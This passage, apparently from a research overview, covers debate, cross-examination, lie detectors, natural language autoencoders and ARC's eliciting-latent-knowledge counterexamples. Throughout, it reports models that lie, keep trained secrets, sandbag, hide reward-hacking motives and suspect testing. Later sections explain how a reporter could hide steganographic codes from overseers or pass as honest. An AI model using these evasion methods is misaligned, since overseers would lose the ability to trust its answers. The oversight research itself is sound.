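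In a preliminary experiment, 192 people could talk to a language model before answering. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to always accept its answers. Others also read a one-turn debate, with the model's best argument for each answer, and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that seeing both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not enough to produce an overall advantage.

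In the main experiment, 106 participants read the model's answer and then did their own research online. Half also received the model's suggestions for how to check its claims. The suggestions gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several turns, so their results are not evidence against that form of debate. The results do suggest that a method of judging should at least do better than trusting the system every time, which is a harder baseline than consultancy.

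In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model answered better than either did alone. A later reanalysis found that, on factual questions, conversations that led to a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, while those that led to a wrong one averaged 5.6. Accuracy was highest among people who didn't consult the model. This pattern fits people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model, which would leave nobody checking the model on the questions where people knew least. But harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations.

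## Cross-examination

A judge or an opposing debater can also question the system that gave an answer. In a cross-examination, the examiner chooses each follow-up question based on the answers so far.

Consistency checks written before the system answers can only apply rules that hold for every answer, such as the negation rule. Follow-up questions can test details that the system brought up itself. In the debate about the vault, for example, Alice said that the pedestal had its own light, which nobody would have thought to include in a list of checks. An examiner could ask which circuit powers the light and compare the answer with the wiring plan. A system that makes up its account as it goes has to keep each new detail compatible with the earlier ones without knowing what the examiner will ask next.

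### A word that changes its meaning

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain the rule that lets debaters question saved copies of their opponents. They developed it at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, using physics puzzles such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Dishonest debaters could often keep judges from reaching that accuracy by using vague terms.

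In a simple case, Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports this with two smaller claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Bob has to choose one point to attack, and the next round covers only that point. If he says that there aren't two primes between 5 and 10, Alice replies that "between" includes both ends, so 5 and 7 both count. If he says instead that she has counted 5 twice, she replies that "between 5 and 10" starts after 5. Each reply is reasonable, but no single meaning of "between" makes her whole argument work.

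Barnes and colleagues let Bob question a copy of Alice from the moment she made the claim. He asks what "between 5 and 10" means in mathematical symbols. The copy doesn't know which point he will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If it answers "more than 5 and at most 10", Bob attacks the claim that this range contains two primes. If it answers that 5 is included, he attacks the addition. He can quote the copy's answer to the judge if Alice later gives a different one.

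There were only two possible meanings, so Bob could have asked Alice herself which one she meant before choosing his target. This was harder in the physics debates, where debaters had 250 characters for an argument. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice with the air inside it, to a volume or a weight, and to water or air. Clarifying every term in front of the judge would have used up the whole debate. Debaters question copies outside the debate, and the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

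Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues had to approximate the rule. In one version, if Alice gives an answer Bob didn't expect, the players go back to the round in question, settle her answer and replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing player could keep going back. The researchers say cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples. Barnes later told AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that it had helped make their debate rules feel much more promising.

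### Why the copies must be separate

Separate copies of Alice can't adjust their answers to fit one another, just as suspects can't when police question them in separate rooms. Bob may put the same question to about ten copies and choose which answers to show the judge. If each copy picks one of two meanings at random, the chance that all ten agree is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, so Bob will almost certainly have a contradiction to show. If the copies nearly always pick the same meaning, he knows which one to attack.

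A puzzle about colours shows how much it can help to question copies separately. Alice claims that she can colour three points red or blue so that no two points match, which is impossible. If she hears both of Bob's questions, she can answer "red" and "blue" for any two points he names, and he never catches her. If he instead asks separate copies of her about one point each, no copy knows which other point he has asked about. Any fixed plan gives two of the points the same colour, so Bob can catch her by asking about those two. If the copies have no fixed plan, he can ask several of them about the same point until two disagree.

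The same method would work for a network with 2¹⁰⁰ points. Alice could never write out her colouring, but the judge would still need only two short answers. This is the idea behind the claim that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. It includes everything in PSPACE and probably more, though nobody has proved that it is larger. Complexity theorists found the same difference for a questioner who has no debater to help. Such a questioner can settle problems in PSPACE by questioning one respondent with unlimited computing power, and problems in NEXP by questioning two who can't communicate with each other.

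Like the PSPACE theorem, the claim about debate requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which two of 2¹⁰⁰ points clash and how Alice's copies will answer. Barnes and Christiano later wrote that if the honest debater can only do a polynomial amount of computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, MA, meaning those with a short proof that the judge can check quickly using random choices. Cross-examination therefore removes ambiguity but doesn't prevent obfuscated arguments.

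Training could also be unstable. Barnes and colleagues compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Teammates need a shared rule to match their moves, but their opponents know the same rule and can use it to beat them. Similarly, a dishonest debater benefits if its own copies can predict its answers but its opponent can't. Barnes and colleagues think this game has no equilibrium.

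*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "cross-examination" for a related game without copies. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow. For a computation with m steps of the simplest kind, the judge has to read only log₂(m) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million steps. Writing out every step commits Alice before Bob chooses which one to challenge, just as questioning an earlier copy does. The result assumes that Bob can always find the bad step.

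### One language model questions another

Judges can also use cross-examination without a debate. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model question another about a factual claim. The examination had three stages:

1. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions about it. The model that made the claim answers them.
2. The examiner reads the answers and may ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns.
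3. The examiner rules that the claim is correct or incorrect. If it gives no clear ruling, the claim counts as rejected.

In the paper's example, a model claimed that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to have a beard. The examiner asked whether Roman emperors commonly wore beards, and the model said no. The examiner then asked whether any record or painting showed Augustus with one, and the model said no again, so the examiner rejected the claim.

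The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of four sets. They measured precision, the share of rejected claims that were really false, and recall, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. These are the results when ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) played both roles and the verdict was the majority of three examinations, compared with simply asking the model whether it was sure:

| Question set | Precision, examined | Recall, examined | Precision, "Are you sure?" | Recall, "Are you sure?" |
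|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 86.6% | 75.8% | 82.3% | 25.2% |
| TriviaQA | 84.5% | 80.8% | 79.9% | 17.9% |
| Natural Questions | 82.3% | 76.1% | 85.2% | 29.1% |
| PopQA | 87.0% | 84.0% | 78.4% | 35.7% |

ChatGPT got about 19% of the LAMA questions wrong. At the rates in the table, an examiner checking 1,000 such claims would reject about 145 of the 191 false ones and about 22 true ones.

The contribution of the follow-up questions is less clear. With GPT-3 in both roles on Natural Questions, the F1 score was 78.0 out of 100 for the majority of three examinations and 68.3 without follow-up questions. Cohen and colleagues take this as evidence that follow-up questions matter, but a single examination with them scored 68.5. If the version without them was also a single examination, nearly all of the difference came from voting. The researchers also say that whether the examiner bases its ruling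 on the answers needs further study. An examiner that already knew that Augustus had no beard could have reached its ruling without the answers.

### Questions unrelated to the answer

An examiner may be able to detect a lie without asking about the suspicious answer. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, wrote 48 yes-or-no questions to ask a model after any answer. Some were about lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?") and some were simple factual questions. Others had no sensible answer, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. The researchers asked each question from the same point in the conversation, so no reply could influence another. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the 48 replies whether the model had just lied.

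This method borrows the idea of separate copies from cross-examination, but it isn't cross-examination in the full sense because the list is fixed. It also avoids asking for a confession. Asking didn't work with GPT-3.5, which stood by its lies more than 80% of the time under follow-up questioning and never admitted one when asked "Did you just lie?"

The researchers trained the classifier on cases where they told GPT-3.5 to lie. Its AUC was above 0.99 on new topics and 0.76 on role-plays where the model had a reason to lie but wasn't told to, such as selling an unhealthy breed of dog. When a user suggested a wrong answer and the model agreed, the AUC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies raised this to 0.74. The classifier's score also closely followed the chance that the model would lie again. A model that lied once and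 was then told to be truthful could pass as honest, so the classifier may detect a general readiness to lie more than the lie in question.

The models in both of these 2023 studies are long out of date, and later tests have been less encouraging. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested an updated version of the unrelated questions on models they had trained to keep a secret. One model believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender, and another deliberately did badly at maths. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) was 0.85 on models told to lie about trivia, but 0.50, the same as guessing, on the models with secrets. It was also close to guessing when a model's prompt told it to keep the gender secret, so training wasn't the only cause. A model that lies about one subject may answer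 unrelated questions normally.

Cooney and colleagues had more success with a probe that reads a model's activations as it answers "yes" or "no" to a question like "Did you lie in the last message?" The probe can detect a lie even if the model denies it. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.81 on lies about trivia and 0.65 on the trained secrets. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

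Adding a question of this type doesn't reliably improve other probes. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a probe with and without an added exchange in which the user asks whether the model responded truthfully and the model says yes. The exchange made little difference overall, though it improved detection with Llama models on some data and worsened it with Qwen models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) is closer to real cross-examination. Its probe training data includes follow-up questions, and a language model wrote 51% of them to suit the conversation, for example by asking the speaker to commit to specifics.

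### How an examiner can be misled

Suspects in separate rooms can tell the same false story if they agreed on it beforehand. Copies of a model don't need to agree beforehand, because whatever led one copy to the story will probably lead the others to it too. Debate can still work in this case, since Bob can attack the story once Alice has committed to it, but he needs a flaw that the judge can see. Cohen and colleagues saw the same problem in models that were merely mistaken. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six), and gave the same number when the examiner asked how many it has. In a sample of 96 examinations, the model had given at least one wrong answer in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim. The researchers suggest that models may hold sets of false facts that agree with each other.

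An examiner may also not know what to ask. The models with a secret about the user's gender denied it when asked directly. But when a user asked one of them to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". On new tasks where the user's gender was relevant, the newer of the two base models acted on its belief about the user's gender or mentioned it in its reasoning 78% of the time. Asking for a French translation is an excellent test, but an examiner has little reason to try it without already suspecting that the secret is about gender.

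Honest systems can also fail cross-examination. If an honest model gives a careless answer one time in ten, asking ten separate copies will produce at least one careless answer about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An opponent who chooses which answers to quote will quote that one. Comparing rates of contradiction would be fairer than treating one contradiction as proof of dishonesty, but the judge would need to know how often an honest system contradicts itself on questions of that type.

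Pressure causes a different kind of error. The low AUC for agreeing with users suggests that models may give up their usual answer when a user hints at another one. An examiner who keeps questioning a true answer could therefore produce the contradiction they were looking for. Cooney and colleagues prepared their probe's training data by discarding cases in which a model had answered honestly and then confessed to lying. A judge who doesn't know the truth can't remove false confessions this way.

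### Questioning a human simulator

Follow-up questions work against a liar whose story is unfinished, but not against a human simulator with a complete model of human belief. The simulator passes consistency checks, even when the examiner chooses each question based on earlier answers, because all its answers come from one probability distribution. Questioning separate copies doesn't help either, because every copy does the same calculation from the same evidence. If the examiner can compare the answers only with human belief, they will match perfectly, because the simulator derives them from human belief.

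Suppose a good fake screen hides the theft. The simulator reports that the diamond is on its pedestal, nobody has entered, and the lamp explains the slight change in brightness at ten past twelve. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and a screen is blocking the camera. The examiner asks how the thief got in. If the predictor inferred the screen from its effect on the light without working out the thief's route, the honest answer is "I don't know." An examiner who judges by plausibility will prefer the simulator, which gives an ordinary explanation for everything. Barnes and Christiano expected this kind of difficulty, writing that without ground truth, any system of incentives is likely to reward the answer that sounds plausible to human supervisors.

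The examiner can do better with evidence that doesn't come from human belief. If the simulator answers that the pedestal has its own light, the wiring plan may prove that answer wrong. But once a person has seen the plan, a simulator that takes it into account will stop mentioning the light, though it may still answer that the diamond is safe.

A real simulator might also be incomplete. A network could learn to imitate human beliefs about diamonds and cameras well, but beliefs about dust or air pressure in the vault poorly. Its answers about dust or air pressure might then conflict with its other answers. Training the system to avoid such conflicts could lead it to report the information represented in the predictor, or to imitate human beliefs about dust and air pressure as well.

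## Testing an answer by what it predicts or reconstructs

A judge can also check answers against the predictor itself, because researchers can record its activations and observe its behaviour on any input. A correct account of a hidden variable should help someone reconstruct those activations or predict that behaviour, so a judge can score the account by how much it helps.

In the SmartVault, a score of this kind ought to expose the human simulator. When a fake screen hides a theft, the predictor's activations represent the screen. Someone trying to reconstruct those activations will come closer if they are told about the screen than if they are told only that the diamond is safe, because then they will reconstruct the activations for a night with no theft. A judge can measure this difference without knowing what happened in the vault.

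### Rebuilding an activation from words

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, learns to describe activations from this kind of score. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each NLA involves three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model reads a text. Researchers record one of its activations, h, a long list of numbers from one layer at one word.
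2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description, z, a few short paragraphs long.
3. The reconstructor reads z, but neither h nor the text, and outputs a list of numbers, ĥ, that should match h.

The target model never changes. Training adjusts the other two to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

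FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

Without further training, a copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. So the researchers first gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet broke off. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. After this stage, the FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4. In the main stage of training, the verbalizer wrote new descriptions and received more reward when the reconstructor's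 error was smaller. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became gibberish while the FVE went up.

### Checks against known facts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose five kinds of case in which they could expect an activation to encode a particular fact, and checked whether the descriptions revealed it. Results improved during training for all three models, though sometimes only a little: the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. This NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests, so FVE may be a poor guide when comparing NLAs for different models. The researchers also note that a language model with the original text would probably do well on all five tests.

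Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed errors in the model that scored its answers and to conceal this. An automated auditor with an NLA discovered this motive between 12% and 15% of the time without seeing the training data, while auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time. The results depended heavily on the layer, as output from NLAs for a later layer included some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

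### False claims that survive training

Many claims in the descriptions are about the text the target model was reading, so anyone can check them against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of these claims were false and that this share stayed roughly flat throughout training. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

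Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that appeared at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description raised the reconstructor's error more than deleting a false one. Training did not remove the falsehoods, though one would expect it to, given this difference.

In September 2026, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and truth separately. One language model answered questions using only the description, for example by picking the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. Another compared each claim in the description with the text. These are the results for four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models:

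| Target model | Facts about the text recovered | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The researchers also trained new NLAs for three open models. As the FVE rose, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common. An index combining the two correlated with the FVE at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. This is worse than the result for the Claude models, where the rate stayed flat, perhaps because the open models were smaller or the judges applied different standards.

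The descriptions also became more informative. The researchers tested this by comparing each text's description with the description of a very similar text with a different answer, as with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Early in training, the text's own description typically made the correct answer two or three times as probable as the other description did. Within a few hundred updates, that ratio had risen to between about three and eleven.

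Lek and colleagues say they measured whether the text supports a claim, not whether the claim is faithful to the model's computation. A claim that the text doesn't support could still be true of the activation, because a model halfway through a sentence may represent a wrong guess about what comes next. But this can't explain every unsupported claim, since one description gave three incompatible versions of the same man's name.

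### Training from false explanations

Lek and colleagues cite an experiment on how much the starting guesses matter. The experimenters trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. For one, Claude wrote its usual guesses about each snippet. For the other, they asked it for nonsense that was related to the snippet but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. A language model then judged the claims in the NLAs' descriptions against the text:

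| | Usual guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before the main stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged plausible before the main stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged plausible at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up with almost the same FVE, although one made more than ten times as many plausible claims as the other. A judge who saw only the FVE would have had little reason to prefer either.

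The main stage does remove some kinds of bad text. In another run, the experimenters added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every guess, and it disappeared from the descriptions within the first eighth of training. The reconstructor can't use a sentence that is the same for every activation to tell them apart, though it can use a false sentence that changes with the text.

The good scores may come mostly from a few true details. Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly, even when it made everything else up. An NLA whose starting guesses consisted only of the final paragraph, which is mostly about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

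The other possibility is that the false claims carry information. The reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's descriptions, so it can learn what they tend to mean. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the text gave a singer's real surname as Grizzell, and the description gave it as "Gellell" and "Ellzell". A reconstructor might get useful information about the correct spelling from these wrong names, even though they would mislead a human reader.

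Lek and colleagues also prove that the score can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. If the reconstructor outputs "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation points right, 4 when it points left, and 2 when it points up or down, for an average of 2. If a description truthfully rules out "up" and "down", the error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, so the average is still 2 even though the description has halved the possibilities.

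Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor must remove the noise with the help of the description. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", knowing that the direction is horizontal is enough to identify it as "right", so the description earns a reward. This method reduced the share of unsupported claims from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus, while the descriptions remained about as useful. The researchers acknowledge that this reward, too, can favour false wording that helps reconstruct the activation.

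### The steganography counterexample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had considered the same difficulty in 2022, when its contest for solutions drew 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes a popular strategy, which is to train a reporter (ARC's word for the question-answering system) to be useful to another AI. This auxiliary model uses the reporter's answers to perform some task, and the reporter earns a reward if the answers help. In the most common version, the task is to guess the predictor's activations, which is also the reconstructor's task in an NLA.

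The strategy improves on the simpler idea of rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's state. A human simulator could pass that test by using the state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the footage. But an auxiliary model with limited computing power would have difficulty reconstructing the activations from those answers. A direct translator's answers contain the information in a simple form, so they should help the auxiliary model more.

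ARC's first counterexample is steganography, hiding a message inside text that appears to be about something else. If a reporter writes 20 sentences and can phrase each in two equivalent ways, its choices of phrasing can carry 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million messages. The auxiliary model can learn the code while a human reader sees only ordinary prose.

A reporter can also hide information in answers that people can't check. Suppose there are 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions of this type, and the true answer to each is "yes" 10% of the time. Honest answers to all of them carry about 47 bits, because most are a predictable "no". A reporter that ignores the truth and uses the answers as a code can send 100 bits. If the score depends on how much the auxiliary model learns, the false answers score higher than the honest ones.

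The contestants proposed two main fixes. One was to strip out anything that doesn't affect the meaning, or to ask only questions with a few possible answers. The other was to require all the answers to be consistent, so that the reporter couldn't make up each one independently.

The harder counterexample gets around both. The reporter describes an entire imaginary world that fits everything the human can see, and encodes a message in its choice of world. Its answers are consistent because they all describe the same world, and paraphrasing them doesn't destroy the message because their meaning carries it. In the SmartVault, a reporter might describe where a guard left his coffee in a corner the camera can't see, and use the cup's position to encode some of the predictor's activations.

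Refusing to ask about coffee wouldn't stop the reporter from using its answers as a code. Whenever tampering is possible, the footage leaves many relevant facts open, including whether tampering has happened, and the reporter can use its answer to that question as part of the code too. ARC wasn't sure that such an efficient code always exists, so it treated the code's existence as a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that only the harder counterexample could defeat.

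Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the wording of their NLAs' descriptions carried a code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence that the first counterexample doesn't apply to these NLAs. It is much weaker evidence against the harder one, because a false claim keeps its meaning through all three changes.

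Rewriting the descriptions to remove contradictions, however, lowered the FVE substantially. The researchers attribute the drop to lost information and don't consider it clear evidence of steganography. But when two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so the FVE would also drop if false claims had been helping the reconstructor. The rewriting may also have removed true details, which would explain the drop without steganography.

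### Predicting behaviour with CHIVE

A judge can avoid private codes by asking for a prediction of something people can observe. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that produces such tests from ordinary conversations.

In one example, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain some code. The code included a function, randomNum, that multiplies a random fraction by the parameter max, rounds down and adds the parameter min. With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, typically 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the mistake.

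CHIVE works in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts.
2. An investigating model reads them and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes.
4. Another model judges whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

The researchers base their labels on the measured changes and don't assume the explanation is correct, even when it is persuasive. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the cases in between. The false claims are still plausible, because the investigator thought those edits were worth trying.

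This kind of test can expose a bad explanation. In one case, a model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its written reasoning it attributed this to the show's popularity. But the show was also first on the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether tools that read activations help with these forecasts. A predicting model saw the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations) or a sparse autoencoder (which breaks an activation down into labelled features). These are the AUCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

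| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predicting models, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. More tool calls, better prompts and a different target model didn't change the conclusion.

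The tools did affect individual forecasts. With the NLA, Claude was more likely to say that an edit would make no difference. This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%, so the effects roughly cancelled out. In one case, Gemma had looked up a streamer called "xqc" whom the user never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of another tool, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and Claude wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

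Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the tools' output lacks the relevant kind of information. It nearly always mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but these were already visible in the conversation. The NLA's output contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%).

A description can still be valuable if it suggests an explanation that nobody had thought of. NLAs seemed to do this when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions showed a fixation on the user's supposed native language, and researchers later found training data that wrongly paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. But two older Claude models could often guess the cause when Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to them. One model included the right cause in its first three guesses in all 10 attempts,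 and the other did so in 6 of 10.

In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues give three reasons not to draw strong conclusions from the negative result. The behaviours they tested were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, while Anthropic tends to use these tools on more sophisticated behaviour, which may have clearer internal representations. Investigators also concentrate on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific or surprising. Finally, anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions by trying the edit, so the tools matter most for questions outside the test. The researchers still see failure on simple, checkable cases as a bad sign for harder ones.

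### Training models to forecast their own behaviour

CHIVE's measured outcomes can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 40,000 claims about its own. Both improved substantially on new claims, and their AUCs came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's.

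The improvement carried over to a different kind of question. Users described a moral dispute and gave their own opinion, and the researchers asked the model whether its verdict would have differed without it. Before training, the smaller model always answered "yes". Afterwards, it recognised 82% of the cases in which the opinion had changed its verdict and wrongly answered "yes" in 9% of the others. The larger model recognised only 11%, with no false alarms. It ranked the cases much better than that figure suggests, but its threshold for answering "yes" was badly placed, as the smaller model's was in the logic puzzles.

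A model could make such forecasts by consulting its own internal state, or by learning general patterns in how it behaves. To find out which, Karvonen and colleagues trained one model on claims about itself and a second model on the same claims about the first. The first model's forecasts were no better than the second's, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. The gain therefore provides no evidence that the models were reporting hidden variables. An earlier study found an advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of models on a narrower task, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.

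Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models make forecasts but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An explanation's usefulness score therefore depends on which model uses it.

Whether this test favors true answers also depends on what the user is trying to predict. One proposal in ARC's contest was to reward a reporter when its answers help people predict future video. ARC replied that the human simulator would do better than the direct translator. When a screen hides the theft, the human simulator says the diamond is safe, so a person expects to see a diamond in the video and is right. The direct translator says the diamond is gone, and a person who hears only that will wrongly expect to see an empty pedestal.

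### From changed behaviour to beliefs

Anthropic's reports on new models contain a different type of claim from CHIVE's, such as that a model viewed getting around its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues observe that this is reassuring only if it implies that the model would not have gotten around them if it hadn't viewed doing so as legitimate. That is a causal claim, and they consider the output of activation-reading tools only suggestive evidence for it.

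Even if editing a prompt changes a model's behaviour as predicted, that doesn't establish that the model held the belief being tested. Suppose a model behaves worse when someone deletes the word "simulation" from its prompt. It may have believed it was being tested, or the word may make cautious replies more likely, as it does in much of the text the model learned from. Both explanations predict the same change. A model could also hold a belief that doesn't affect its behaviour, and observing its behaviour after an edit wouldn't reveal that belief.

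How to interpret a description also depends on where in the transcript it appears. In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 when the answer was 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the word where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered a mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. A different method of tracing the computation indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator.

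The same researchers used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-benchVerified, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe the suspicion itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to look more realistic. It also rose or fell when they added numbers to the model's activations to push it towards or away from representing a test.

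These results support using the measure to compare conditions, which is all the researchers claim for it. They don't fully separate a belief from a description of the input. One of the phrases the researchers counted as a sign of suspicion mentioned a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known science exam), and a model could recognise that style without concluding anything about its own situation. In the other test, the researchers had added a representation of being tested to the activations just before the NLA read them.

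Intervening on activations can provide stronger evidence, because the prompt stays the same. In one experiment, researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description of an activation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations at a single point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

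The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the thing to produce, so the result is hard to explain as a direct push towards certain words, and it suggests that the description captured something that influenced the choice. But the evidence is limited. The original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. In a similar experiment, their attempt to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

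Karvonen and colleagues had to exclude interventions from their comparison of tools, because a predicting model that could change the prompt or the activations could run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their negative result therefore applies only to reading activations. In the SmartVault, interventions would be more useful than edits to the input, because a theft hidden behind a perfect screen changes the predictor's internal state but not the footage it predicts.

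ARC's contest included a strategy based on this idea. The tester picks a question and an alternative answer, such as "there is no screen". An algorithm finds the smallest change to the predictor's activations that makes the reporter give that answer, then reruns the later parts of the predictor's computation. The reporter answers other questions about the altered situation, and a person judges whether the answers make sense together. If the reporter were a direct translator, the change would remove the screen from the predictor's representation of the vault, and the rerun computation would reflect its absence.

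ARC's counterexample is a reporter that checks one part of the predictor's computation for alterations. As long as that part looks normal, the reporter behaves as a human simulator. If that part has been altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a code for what to suppose, and answers as a human would under that supposition. Writing the code takes a smaller change than removing the screen from the predictor's representation of the vault, so the algorithm would make that change instead. The reporter's answers would then be consistent with one another, although none of them came from what the predictor represents about the vault.

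## Estimating accuracy from disagreement among fallible judges

People can also put the same questions to several judges and count how often each pair agrees. This doesn't require an answer key, and under certain assumptions the counts are enough to work out each judge's accuracy.

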